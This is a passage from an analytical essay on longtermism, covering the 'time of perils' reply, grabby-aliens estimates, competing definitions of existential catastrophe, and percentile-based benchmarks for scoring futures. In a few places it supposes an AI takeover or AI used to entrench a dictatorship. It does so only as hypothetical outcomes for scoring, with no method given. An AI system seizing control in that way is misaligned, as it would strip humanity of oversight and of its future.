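The usual reply is that we live in a "time of perils". On this view, extinction risk is high now because new technology has given us the power to destroy ourselves, but it will fall to a very low level if we learn to manage that power.

A lasting fall in risk would greatly extend humanity's expected future. If the risk stays at 10% per century, humanity can expect to last about nine centuries. If it drops to 0.01% per century after two centuries and stays there, humanity can expect about 8,100. If the drop comes after ten centuries, the figure is about 3,500. If it comes after fifty, the figure is only about 60, because humanity probably won't survive that long.

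The reply therefore needs a short dangerous period and a very large drop in risk. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting both. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser and more united. Thorstad answers that some countries already have at least 5% of the world's people, so a united humanity would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as such a country does now. He thinks uniting would reduce the risk, but by much less than the reply needs.

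Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their resources on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, this can eventually drive existential risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that in the model the danger comes from consumption, while most people who think the risk is high blame technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, and he sees little sign that they do.

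Spreading through space might protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes. Tarsney warns that it might offer much less protection from engineered diseases or hostile AI, which are probably the larger risks. Thorstad leaves aside one of the most important possibilities, that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the risks.

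There is a stronger reply that doesn't need the risk to fall at all. Nobody knows what the long-run risk is, and expected lifespans depend mostly on the lowest rates that might be true. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk is 10% per century for ever, and a 1% chance that it is one in a million. The expected number of centuries is

0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 999,999 ≈ 10,000

That is a million years, the same as Newberry assumes for Earth. Tarsney notes more generally that uncertainty about r acts like a risk that declines over time, because the longer a civilisation survives, the more likely it is to be one of the safe ones.

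Thorstad's argument is therefore strong against anyone who is confident that the risk is high and permanent. It is less useful for estimating the expected number of lives, because even a small chance of lasting safety can account for most of that number. In this example, though, there is a 99% chance of a future that lasts only about ten centuries on average.

### What if someone else wants the same stars?

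Even if humanity survives and spreads, other civilisations might already have claimed much of the affectable universe. Plausible estimates of how often intelligent civilisations arise span more than 200 orders of magnitude, according to work that Tarsney cites.

In 2021, the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues modelled "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a large fraction of the speed of light and visibly change the regions they control. If advanced life depends on several very unlikely steps, most of it should appear much later than we did, on planets around stars that last far longer than the Sun. Hanson and colleagues suggest that we are early because grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers. In their model, we don't see these civilisations because they expand so fast that their light arrives only shortly before they do.

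"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that each grabby civilisation will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If humanity's share were in that range, instead of Ord's 20 billion, and value were linear in resources, the physical benchmark would be between about 700 and 200,000 times smaller. A flourishing Milky Way would still achieve at most 0.001% of it.

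These estimates depend on how we reason from the fact that we exist. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* compares several approaches. One treats us as randomly drawn from all observers who actually exist, and another from all who might have existed. The estimated chance that we will meet rivals depends on this choice and on whether planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life. The affectable universe could still be empty.

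Other civilisations also matter if humanity dies out. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that another species on Earth would develop a civilisation if humans alone went extinct. Greaves and colleagues call the chance of humanity evolving again "tiny", but a successor wouldn't have to be human. If one took 100 million years to appear, only about 2% of the galaxies we can now reach would have become unreachable. A pandemic that killed every human but spared other species might therefore leave most of the future's expected value intact, if the successors were likely to use the future about as well as we would.

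### How do aliens change the score?

Forethought estimates a roughly 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no civilisation from Earth did. Because it counts only the difference that life from Earth makes, it has to subtract any good that aliens would have done with the resources we take.

Let f* be the value of a best feasible future with no aliens, and f the expected value of our future with no aliens. Our expected score is then F = f / f*. Now suppose that, without us, aliens would use a fraction A of the resources that we would have used. Forethought assumes that each side gets half of these contested resources, that both use them equally well in expectation, and that value is linear. It gives the corrected score as

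F = (f − fA/2) / (f* − fA/2)

This subtracts the good that aliens would have done with the half they lose to us, but it leaves out the half that we lose to them.

A direct count includes both. We use only 1 − A/2 of our original resources, which gives an expected value of f(1 − A/2). Our presence also costs the aliens fA/2, so the difference we make is f(1 − A/2) − fA/2 = f(1 − A). In a best feasible future we use our share perfectly, and the difference is f*(1 − A/2) − fA/2. The score is therefore

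F = f(1 − A) / (f*(1 − A/2) − fA/2)

If the score without aliens is 10%, the two formulas give these results:

| Share that aliens would have used (A) | Forethought's formula | Direct count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 7.7% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 0% |

Forethought is right that aliens lower the score, as both columns show, but its formula understates the drop. The error hardly matters when A is small. The last row shows most clearly that the direct count is correct. If aliens would have used everything as well as we would, our presence makes no difference on average, and the score should be zero.

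The result also depends on what the aliens value. If they would do nothing worthwhile with the resources, no value is lost when we take them, and the score stays at 10%. If A is 0.5 and the aliens would use the resources more than three times as well as we would, our expected score is negative.

For comparisons with an AI takeover, Forethought moves the zero point to a universe where worthless AI systems have spread, and it says that aliens still lower F. A direct calculation doesn't support this if the AI systems would take the same half of the contested resources that we would. The aliens would then keep the other half in either case, so their contribution cancels out. The expected difference we make is f(1 − A/2) and the best feasible difference is f*(1 − A/2), so the score is again f / f*. With A at 0.5, both differences are a quarter smaller than in an empty universe, but the score is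 still 10%.

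## What counts as possible when people speak of humanity's potential?

Extinction is the usual zero point for scoring futures, but longtermists want to avoid other outcomes too. A permanent global dictatorship could leave billions of people alive and still ruin almost everything that might have come later. Philosophers group such outcomes with extinction under the name "existential catastrophe", which they usually define as the loss of humanity's potential. To tell whether an event is an existential catastrophe, we therefore have to know what was possible before it and what is still possible afterwards.

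### How Bostrom and Ord define it

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom calls a risk existential if it could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end, or cause the "permanent and drastic destruction" of that life's chances of developing well. In *The Precipice*, Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent. Ord does not need to mention extinction separately, because an extinct humanity has no potential left.

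Bostrom describes four ways in which this loss can happen. Humanity might go extinct before reaching technological maturity, or survive without ever reaching it. It might also reach maturity in a badly flawed way, or reach it with good prospects and later ruin them. A flaw counts if it leaves humanity with only a small part of the value it could otherwise have realised and nobody can feasibly correct it. Bostrom's definition therefore depends on judgements about what humanity could feasibly have achieved and whether it can feasibly recover.

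A very happy civilisation could still be an existential catastrophe on this definition. One of Bostrom's examples is a future that has vast numbers of very happy minds but lacks some other crucial ingredient of a maximally valuable future. A total utilitarian would also have to call a permanent common-sense utopia an existential catastrophe if humanity could otherwise have made full use of the affectable universe.

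Ord chose not to define exactly how the set of possible futures determines our potential. In a note to his definition, which Joseph Carlsmith discusses in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he mentions that potential could be the value of the best future open to us, or the expected value of our future if we followed the best possible policy. Greaves considers both options and a third, the expected value of the future given how people are likely to behave.

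### One takeover, measured three ways

The choice matters most when a disaster leaves some chance of recovery. In a case Greaves calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", a totalitarian regime takes over the world and uses advanced technology to make itself very likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is still about a 1% chance that people will overthrow it.

To compare the three measures, suppose that the best future is worth 100 units, and that extinction and permanent dictatorship are both worth 0. Before the takeover, humanity would certainly reach the best future if everyone always acted for the best. Since people don't, the actual chance is 50%.

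After the takeover, automated systems enforce the regime, and even its rulers can't simply switch them off. If everyone, including the rulers, tried to dismantle these systems, they would have a 50% chance of succeeding, and success would lead to the best future. Given how people actually behave, the regime has a 1% chance of being overthrown, after which the chance of the best future is 50%, as before.

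| Measure of potential | Before takeover | After takeover | Potential destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best future still possible | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| Expected value under the best policy | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Expected value of the future | 50 | 0.5 | 99% |

People who measure potential differently could agree on every fact in this example and on how good each outcome is, but still disagree about whether the takeover destroyed none of humanity's potential or almost all of it. Ord leaves his threshold for an existential catastrophe vague, but he requires that "very little" potential remains. By that standard, the takeover is an existential catastrophe only if potential means expected value.

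### Almost nothing becomes impossible

If potential is the value of the best future still possible, it can fall but never rise, because an impossible future can't become possible later. Greaves gives the example of someone who skips a party where they would have met their soulmate. Their best possible life might now be worse than it was that morning.

But skipping the party doesn't strictly rule anything out, since the two might still meet some other way. Even human extinction wouldn't strictly rule out a great future, because there is a tiny but nonzero probability that a random quantum fluctuation would recreate everyone exactly. If anything with a nonzero probability counts as possible, extinction doesn't change humanity's best possible future, and nothing counts as an existential catastrophe.

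The obvious response is to count only realistic possibilities. Greaves replies that realistic possibilities differ from fanciful ones in how probable they are, and that once probabilities matter, expected value is the most natural measure to use. The last step needs more argument, because someone could use a cut-off instead, as MacAskill does with his 99.99th percentile. A cut-off can exclude the quantum fluctuation, but it doesn't help with the dictatorship case unless it also excludes a 1% chance of overthrow.

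A 1% chance is too large to dismiss as fanciful, yet the takeover seems to be exactly the kind of event the term "existential catastrophe" is meant to cover. Ord seems to agree. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes a passage in which he counts disasters that leave "some remote chance of recovery" as existential catastrophes. This is hard to reconcile with the simpler option in his note, since a remote chance of full recovery leaves the best possible future unchanged.

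### What humanity could do and what it will do

Ord's other option accounts for how difficult each future is to reach. It measures potential by how well things would go, on average, if humanity followed the best possible policy.

Greaves doesn't think it is fruitful to define humanity's potential by assuming that everyone will act for the best. Many existential catastrophes, such as permanent global dictatorship, worry people precisely because they don't expect humanity to follow anything like the best policy. Assuming that everyone will act for the best rules out such a dictatorship, so a definition of existential catastrophe that relies on this assumption leaves out a case it ought to include.

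A defender of the best-policy measure could reply that we should reapply it after each event. The best policy would have prevented the takeover, but once the takeover has happened, we can ask how much the best policy could still achieve. In the example above, that amount falls from 100 to 50. If the automated systems were impossible to dismantle, it would fall to 0, and the takeover would be as complete a catastrophe as extinction.

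This works when technology keeps the regime in power, but not when the regime depends on people obeying it. Ord writes that our potential is what humanity can achieve "through the combined actions of each and every human", in a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes elsewhere. That includes the dictator, who could resign, and the soldiers, who could go home. If these actions would end the regime, the best policy still leads to a future worth 100 units, and the takeover has destroyed no potential, even if everyone is sure the dictator will never resign.

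The defender could accept this result and say that humanity still has its potential but is failing to use it. Convergence Analysis also distinguishes losing potential from failing to use it. The distinction fits ordinary language, since a talented student who refuses to study hasn't lost the talent. It also matters in practice, because people might respond differently to a regime they can't remove than to one they could remove but won't.

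But the defender would then need another term for a permanent failure to use our potential, which could be just as bad as extinction. The defender could instead hold the rulers' behaviour fixed and ask only what everyone else could achieve by trying, which is close to how some political philosophers define feasibility. Potential would then depend on whose choices we hold fixed. Greaves's objection therefore seems right if the aim is to pick out every outcome about as bad as extinction, while the best-policy measure is better suited to describing what people can still do.

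### Potential as expected value

The takeover is so bad because it moves a lot of probability from very good futures to very bad ones. Expected value is the standard measure of the loss from such a shift, and Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, is the same thing. She would rather drop "potential" from the official definition and talk about expected value directly.

On the basic version of her definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if

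E(now) − E(event) > α × (E(now) − E(extinction))

E(now) is the current expected value of the future. E(event) is what it would be if the event happened, and E(extinction) is what it would be if humanity immediately and painlessly went extinct. α is the fraction that counts as large, and Greaves thinks that 90% or 50% would be reasonable. In the example, the takeover lowers the expected value by 50 − 0.5 = 49.5 units. This is more than 45, which is 90% of 50, so the takeover counts at either threshold. Because both sides of the formula are differences in value, the result doesn't depend on giving extinction a value of exactly zero.

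Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed a definition of this kind in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), five years before Ord's book. They considered a regime from which humanity has only a slight chance of escaping, and found that Bostrom's definition gives strange results whether or not the regime counts as an existential catastrophe. If it doesn't count, the definition leaves out something we should try to avoid for the same reasons as other existential catastrophes. If it does count and humanity later escapes, the loss wasn't permanent after all. They concluded that "potential isn't binary" and that a good definition should allow for partial losses.

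Under their definition, humanity can suffer two existential catastrophes in a row. The takeover is the first, and the loss of the last chance of escape would be the second, because it would destroy most of the remaining expected value. With the numbers above, the takeover reduces expected value by 49.5 units and the later loss reduces it by only 0.5, about a hundredth as much. The share of remaining expected value that an event destroys is therefore a poor guide to how much effort people should spend on preventing it.

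Greaves's preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent, because of an unrealistic but awkward case. A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in constant torture. The sadist then dies, the victims leave no descendants, and by 2200 life is back to normal. With enough victims, this could reduce expected value by as much as extinction would. But everything that people in 2200 might have hoped for is still open to them. Most people would probably say that their potential is intact, so a definition based on expected value needs the permanence condition to match what "potential" suggests.

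### A definition that depends on a forecast

If we use expected value, we no longer have to identify the best possible future, but we do have to estimate how well the future will go. Carlsmith raises this as a difficulty. To say that an event has drastically reduced the expected value of the future, we need some view about what that value is now, and people disagree greatly about it.

Suppose that some event permanently fixes the future at 8 units of value, when the best possible future was worth 100. An optimist who expected 80 units has lost 90% of the expected value. A pessimist who expected 10 has lost only 20%, and wouldn't call the event an existential catastrophe at either of Greaves's thresholds. If they measured potential by the best future still possible, and agreed that nothing above 8 could happen, both would put the loss at 92%.

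MacAskill's forecast of less than 10% makes him something like the pessimist. On that forecast, an event that fixed the future at 10% of the best feasible value would not lower the future's expected value, even though it would rule out anything better.

This conflicts with what Ord writes about stagnation. According to Ord, if our potential greatly exceeds the current state of civilisation, anything that permanently locked in that state, such as an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress, would be an existential catastrophe. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child may suffer no immediate harm but loses a great deal in the long run. If potential means expected value, we can agree with Ord only if we expect civilisation to become much better than it is now, rather than merely think it could.

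The best-policy measure has an advantage here. If the optimist and the pessimist disagreed only about how wisely people will behave, they would still agree about what the best policy could achieve, and so about how much potential the event destroyed.

### Possible according to whom?

Expected value also depends on whose probabilities we use. In another of Greaves's examples, a regime takes over the world and secretly uses AI to make its rule permanent. Suppose people believe they have a 50% chance of overthrowing it, when in fact they have none, and they discover the truth years later.

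Suppose people discover that a regime that has taken over is permanent. If we calculate expected value from people's evidence and update on this news, the discovery removes all the remaining expected value and so counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds it more natural to say that the takeover was the catastrophe and that people have only now learned how bad it was. She therefore looks at what an event would cause. Discovering that the regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent, so the discovery doesn't reduce the future's value.

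Another solution, and the one Cotton-Barratt and Ord have in mind, is to use objective chances, which don't depend on what anyone knows. On this approach, escape became practically impossible at the moment of the takeover, whatever people believed. The difficulty is choosing the level at which to describe the world. If the fundamental laws of physics are deterministic, a complete physical description gives the actual future a probability of 1 at every moment. Then only one future was ever possible, its expected value never changes, and again there are no existential catastrophes.

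To avoid this, the chances have to come from a less detailed description, like the one John F. Kennedy used when he put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". But descriptions from psychology, biology and political science might all lead to different chances, and Greaves sees no obvious way to choose between them. For that reason she leans towards probabilities based on evidence, though she thinks the choice is close.

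### Can potential grow?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly increases expected value an "existential eucatastrophe", using J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. In the dictatorship example, a successful uprising would raise expected value from 0.5 to 50 units. They suggest that the origin of life was a real example, and perhaps also the rise of multicellular life and of intelligence, if these weren't inevitable.

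Greaves points out that preventing a catastrophe and bringing about a eucatastrophe can be the same task. For example, a treaty might make the future worth 100 units if it succeeds and 10 if it fails. At even odds, the expected value is 55, so success adds 45 units and failure removes 45. Improving the treaty's chances therefore makes a eucatastrophe more likely and a catastrophe less likely. If success is already 99% likely, the expected value is 99.1. Failure would then remove about 90% of it, while success would add less than 1%, so failure would be a catastrophe but success wouldn't be a eucatastrophe.

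If potential means the best future still possible, there can be no eucatastrophes, because any good surprise was already part of that potential. Cotton-Barratt and Ord read Bostrom's definition as a comparison with the most optimistic potential we could reach, and they note that failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is then a catastrophe. A planet where life could have arisen but never did would have been undergoing a catastrophe for billions of years. They think it is much clearer to say that the planet missed a eucatastrophe.

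## How can a probability define the best feasible future?

The best possible future might require extremely unlikely luck, so MacAskill and Moorhouse count a future as feasible only if humanity has a realistic chance of achieving one at least as good.

### One future in ten thousand

In *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse define a best feasible future as any future at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of a well-informed probability distribution over all futures. If a million equally likely futures were ranked from worst to best, the top hundred would be best feasible futures, and the worst of that hundred would set the benchmark. A future at least that good is slightly less likely than tossing thirteen heads in a row with a fair coin.

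The ranking follows one moral view at a time and leaves out uncertainty about which view is right. A total utilitarian and someone who wants most of the universe kept as a nature reserve would put very different futures in the top hundred, so each has their own benchmark.

The definition guarantees at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching the benchmark, and some of the essay's most striking figures depend on that chance. For example, Forethought scores a flourishing Milky Way at one part in 20 billion on a linear view. That score can be right only if humanity has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of using nearly the whole affectable universe, and using it extremely well.

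MacAskill and Moorhouse use a different distribution to assess how hard a near-best future is to reach. It assumes that humanity survives and that people try no more seriously than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. Near-best futures can be much rarer than 1 in 10,000 on that distribution.

A score of 100% isn't the maximum, because it is set by the future at the 99.99th percentile, and some futures are better than that. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* acknowledges that value can exceed 100%, but still treats 100% as the ceiling for F, the expected score of a surviving future. This is usually harmless, since an average is normally well below the 99.99th percentile.

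On a linear view, though, a probability-based definition can go badly wrong. Suppose humanity has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making full use of the affectable universe, and otherwise always ends up with a flourishing Milky Way. Full use is too unlikely to count as the best feasible future, so the flourishing Milky Way is the benchmark. But full use is worth 20 billion times as much, so the expected value is about 200,000 times the benchmark, which gives an expected score of about 20 million per cent.

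### Whose probabilities?

MacAskill and Moorhouse call their distribution "pseudo-objective", following earlier work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. It contains the probabilities that someone would give if they were much better informed than us but still couldn't predict chaotic processes that depend on tiny differences. Such a person might know whether antimatter engines work, but not what the weather will be on the day of a decisive election.

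They don't want to assume a unique objective probability distribution. Greaves's problem with objective chances would arise here too. In a deterministic world, the actual future would have a probability of 1, so it would be its own benchmark and score 100%, however bad it was.

They also don't want the benchmark to depend entirely on the reader's beliefs. If it came only from what a reader believed when they read the essay, the reader could never discover that they had been wrong about how good the best feasible future is. For example, the astronomers who found that the universe was far larger than people had thought should be able to say that people had also been wrong about the best feasible future.

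If the benchmark instead changed whenever beliefs or circumstances changed, the score could fail to register real improvements. Suppose the expected value of the future is 10 units and the benchmark is 100. A new policy doubles the value of every possible outcome. The expected value rises to 20, but the benchmark rises to 200, so the score stays at 10% and the policy seems to have achieved nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to an oasis that recedes as we approach it. They want "best feasible future" to keep referring to the same future whatever we do, much as economists measure growth in the prices of a fixed year. Against the original 100 units, the policy raises the score from 10% to 20%.

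*The Basic Case for Better Futures*, by MacAskill and Philip Trammell, uses a slightly different definition, setting the benchmark at the 99.99th percentile of "your probability distribution over value". The difference can have an enormous effect when people are unsure what technology will allow.

Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that travel between galaxies is possible. If it is, you think humanity has a 5% chance of making full use of the affectable universe. If it isn't, a flourishing Milky Way is the best feasible future. You therefore give full use an overall probability of 1% × 5%, or 0.05%. This is above the 0.01% cut-off, so full use is your benchmark, and a flourishing Milky Way scores one 20-billionth on a linear view.

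A well-informed person would know whether the travel was possible. From your point of view, this person's benchmark has a 99% chance of being a flourishing Milky Way and a 1% chance of being full use. A flourishing Milky Way therefore has an average score of about 99%.

The well-informed version is closer to what people normally mean by "feasible", because not knowing whether an engine works doesn't make it work. But it causes problems when we average scores across benchmarks of different sizes. Suppose the benchmark is equally likely to be 10 units or 1,000. One project would raise the score by 50 percentage points, but only if the benchmark is 10. Another would raise it by 10 percentage points, but only if the benchmark is 1,000.

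The project for the small benchmark raises the average score by 25 points, and the other raises it by 5. In units of value, the first project adds 5 if it works and the second adds 100, so the second is 20 times better in expectation. Using your own distribution avoids this problem because it gives you a single benchmark, but other people will have different benchmarks.

### Why not use the best possible future?

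Suppose people a century from now work out that their world is half as good as the best one history could have produced. They later discover that history had a 10⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ probability of producing a world five times as good as the one they had thought was best. If they measure their world against the best possible one, its score falls from 50% to 10%.

Yet a century earlier, the new outcome was so unlikely that including it would have made no practical difference to the expected value of the future.

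A percentile solves this, because an outcome with a probability of 10⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ doesn't affect it. It is probably also closer to what people have in mind when they picture the best possible future. The absolute maximum is so hard to reason about that they are likely to leave out the most improbable outcomes anyway, and with a percentile they have to state the cutoff.

Choosing a percentile doesn't remove the problem entirely. Suppose the outcome worth five times as much had a probability of 0.02%. If the old benchmark was 100 units, the new one is 500, and a world worth 50 units again falls from 50% of the benchmark to 10%, even though the new outcome adds at most 0.1 units to the expected value.

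Lowering the cut-off to the 99.9th percentile would exclude that outcome, but a similar outcome with a probability of 0.2% would still cause the same drop. A lower percentile only raises the probability an outcome needs in order to cause such a drop.

Another option is to use the average value of all the futures above the cut-off as the benchmark. With a cut-off at the 99.9th percentile, that means averaging the best 0.1% of futures. If a fifth of those are worth 500 units and the rest are worth 100, the average is 180, and the world worth 50 units scores 28%, a smaller drop than the fall to 10%. An outcome with a probability of 10⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ would barely change the average.

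### How much does the cut-off matter?

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a simple model of why good futures might be rare. A future's value might be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so doing badly on one of them can ruin the whole. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors averages 0.78, but the product of its scores is only 0.021. They compare this to a person whose life is going well in every way except for severe depression.

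In the worked example, five independent factors are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the expected value of the future is 0.5⁵, or about 0.031. Nearly three-quarters of futures are worse than this, and the 75th percentile is only 0.034.

The essay gives the value of a best feasible future in this model as 0.48. That is the 99.9th percentile, but the essay's definition uses the 99.99th, which is about 0.64. Using that value lowers the expected score from 6.5% to 4.9%. Measured against a perfect future, with a value of 1, the expected score would be 3.1%.

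These differences are fairly small because no future in the model can be worth more than 1. The cut-off matters far more if the best futures are extremely good. Suppose, for illustration, that value follows a lognormal distribution, so its natural logarithm follows a bell curve. The median future is worth 1 unit, and the standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, is 3. A future one standard deviation above the median is worth about 20 units, and a future two standard deviations above it is worth about 400.

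The expected value of this distribution is e^(σ²/2), or about 90 units. A percentile that is z standard deviations above the median is worth e^(zσ), so the expected score is

e^(σ²/2 − zσ)

At the 99.99th percentile, z is about 3.72 and the benchmark is about 70,000 units.

| Benchmark | Value in the five-factor model | Expected score in the five-factor model | Expected score in the lognormal example |
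|---|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile | 0.28 | 11% | 8.4% |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 6.5% | 0.85% |
| 99.99th percentile | 0.64 | 4.9% | 0.13% |
| Best possible future | 1 | 3.1% | 0% |

(The lognormal distribution has no maximum, so any finite value scores 0% against the best possible future.)

In the lognormal example, someone who uses the 99th percentile would say that we should expect about a twelfth of what is feasible. Someone who uses the 99.99th would say less than a seven-hundredth, even though they agree about how likely every future is and how good it would be. We can't determine from the ordinary idea of feasibility which cut-off is right.

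The cut-off also affects how often a future counts as mostly great, meaning it is worth at least half the benchmark. In the five-factor model, this chance is 1.6% if the benchmark is set at the 99.9th percentile and 0.6% if it is set at the 99.99th. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a moral view is fussy if it gives mostly-great futures a chance of less than about 1%, so the choice of percentile could decide whether a view counts as fussy.

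The choice of benchmark percentile also affects what counts as survival. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* treats a future as having near-zero value if its score is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. S, the probability of surviving, is then the chance that nothing this century locks humanity into such a future. In the lognormal example, 78% of futures are this close to zero if the benchmark is the 99.9th percentile, and 92% are if it is the 99.99th. If events this century settled which future humanity got, raising the benchmark in this way would reduce S from 22% to 8%.

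On a linear view with full use of the affectable universe as the benchmark, permanently settling for common-sense utopia or a flourishing Milky Way would count as a failure to survive. Forethought introduced the threshold because an AI takeover would rarely leave the future with a value of exactly zero, and it concedes that the resulting categories can be unintuitive.

In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse describes a potential "missing mood" in this way of scoring futures, because a very low score can make a future sound barren or hollow. He points out that our world, even without any of its harm and pain, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could.

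### How can pessimism raise the score?

If very good futures become less likely, the benchmark falls. If the value of the future depends on ten factors instead of five, its expected value is 32 times lower, so the expected score against a perfect future falls from 3.1% to 0.1%. The expected score against the 99.99th percentile falls only from 4.9% to 0.9%, because a best feasible future is now worth 0.11.

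In other cases the benchmark falls by a larger proportion than the expected value does, so the score rises. Suppose the future is worth 100 units with probability p and 1 unit otherwise.

If p is 1 in 1,000, the 99.99th percentile is worth 100 units. The expected value is 0.001 × 100 + 0.999 × 1, or about 1.1 units, so the expected score is 1.1%.

If p is 1 in 100,000, the better future is too unlikely to set the benchmark, so the benchmark drops to 1 unit. The expected value drops only slightly, to 1.001 units, and the expected score is now 100%. Someone whose probability for the better future falls this low therefore goes from expecting about a hundredth of what is feasible to expecting all of it.

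The score jumps from about 1% to about 100% as p falls below 1 in 10,000. A policy that raised p from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 would make the better future a hundred times more likely, but the score would fall from 100% to 1.1% if we recalculated the benchmark afterwards.

A defender of the percentile might say that a score measures how far we fall short of what is feasible, so if the 100-unit future isn't feasible, people who end up with 1 unit haven't fallen short. This is a fair reply when there is a sharp limit on what humanity could do. It is less convincing when the limit comes from the choice of 1 in 10,000, since the better future is still possible and a policy might make it more likely.

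The problem also arises with more than two outcomes and without an abrupt jump. In the lognormal example, reducing σ from 3 to 2 while keeping the median at 1 unit makes everything above the median less good. The expected value falls from about 90 units to 7.4, but the benchmark falls by a larger factor, from about 70,000 to 1,700. The future's score therefore more than triples, from 0.13% to 0.43%, even though its expected value is 12 times lower.

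Pessimism about survival can have the same effect, because the definition includes futures in which humanity goes extinct. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and the value of surviving futures follows the lognormal distribution with σ at 3. If humanity were certain to survive, the benchmark would be the 99.99th percentile of surviving futures, and F would be 0.13%.

If there were a 90% chance of extinction, only a tenth of futures would be surviving ones, so the best 0.01% of all futures would be the best 0.1% of surviving ones. The benchmark would fall to the 99.9th percentile of surviving futures, and F would rise to 0.85%, even though those futures would be exactly as good as before. S and F therefore aren't fully separate, because a lower chance of survival can raise F just by lowering the benchmark.

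### Would averaging the best futures help?

The abrupt jump disappears if the benchmark is the average of the best futures. In the two-outcome example, suppose p is 1 in 100,000 and the benchmark is the average of the best 0.01% of futures. A tenth of those are worth 100 units and the rest are worth 1, so the average is 10.9 units and the expected score is about 9%.

| Chance of the 100-unit future | Expected value | Score against the 99.99th percentile | Score against the average of the best 0.01% | Score against a fixed 100 units |
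|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.099 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1.005 | 100% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.001 | 100% | 9.2% | 1.0% |
| 1 in a million | 1.0001 | 100% | 50% | 1.0% |

The score still rises as the better future becomes less likely, though only gradually. In the lognormal example, averaging makes the problem worse. When σ falls from 3 to 2, the score against the average of the best 0.01% rises from 0.04% to 0.23%, more than fivefold. The average depends on how good the very best futures are, so it falls further than the percentile when those futures become less extreme.

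The clear advantage of averaging is that the expected score over all futures never exceeds 100%, because the average of the best futures can't be lower than the average of all futures. In the earlier case, humanity has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making full use of the affectable universe and otherwise gets a flourishing Milky Way. Averaging lowers the expected score in that case from 20 million per cent to 0.01%, which is much more sensible on a linear view, because nearly all the expected value comes from the small chance of full use.

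But an average is still very sensitive to unlikely outcomes. Anything that adds value only to the best 0.01% of futures raises their average by 10,000 times as much as it raises the expected value of the future. If the expected score is 10%, raising the expected value by 0.1% in this way could double the benchmark and halve the score.

A better repair, shown in the last column of the table, is to choose a benchmark and keep it fixed, so that the score rises and falls with the expected value. Forethought does this in a footnote to *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, after conceding that an action could reduce the expected value of the future while raising the future's score. It compares the future before and after an action against the same benchmark, the value you gave a best feasible future before the action.

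One of Forethought's own arguments depends on keeping the benchmark fixed. Nobody knows how much an AI system could achieve with a given amount of computation. If it could achieve a great deal, AI might become dangerous sooner, but the same computation could also support more value. Someone who learns that they have prevented an AI takeover therefore has some reason to think that computation can achieve more in their world, and so to expect more value from the future. If the benchmark rose to match, the score might not improve.

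Fixing the benchmark works well for one person comparing several actions, but it doesn't make two people's scores comparable. In the two-outcome example, an optimist who puts p at 1 in 1,000 starts with a benchmark of 100 units and expects a score of about 1%. A pessimist who puts p at 1 in 100,000 starts with a benchmark of 1 unit and expects a score of about 100%, yet their estimates of the future's value differ by only 10%.

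MacAskill and Moorhouse's well-informed distribution at least gives the optimist and the pessimist the same benchmark to estimate. But they would still have to guess what a well-informed person would think, and if each trusted their own probabilities, they would get the same two scores as before.

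## What if only what plausible institutions could deliver counts?

A civilisation that could reach every galaxy in the affectable universe would still need governments, property rules and treaties to turn those galaxies into good lives. Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, suggests treating institutions as a form of social technology. Anyone who sets a benchmark has to assume some level of social technology as well as physical technology, and political philosophers disagree about what it is fair to assume. They usually write about nearer goals, such as open borders or an end to severe poverty, but their definitions of feasibility also apply to the long-term future.

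### What would happen if people tried?

Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, defend the principle that people ought to do something only if it is feasible for them. They argue that physical possibility is too weak a test of feasibility, because no law of nature prevents someone with no medical training from performing successful brain surgery. They also reject likelihood as the test. In their example, nothing stops a father from watching his daughter's hockey game on Saturday, but he is so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed.

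They solve this by counting an action as feasible when the person would have a reasonable chance of succeeding if they tried. By this test, the father's action is feasible but the untrained surgeon's is not.

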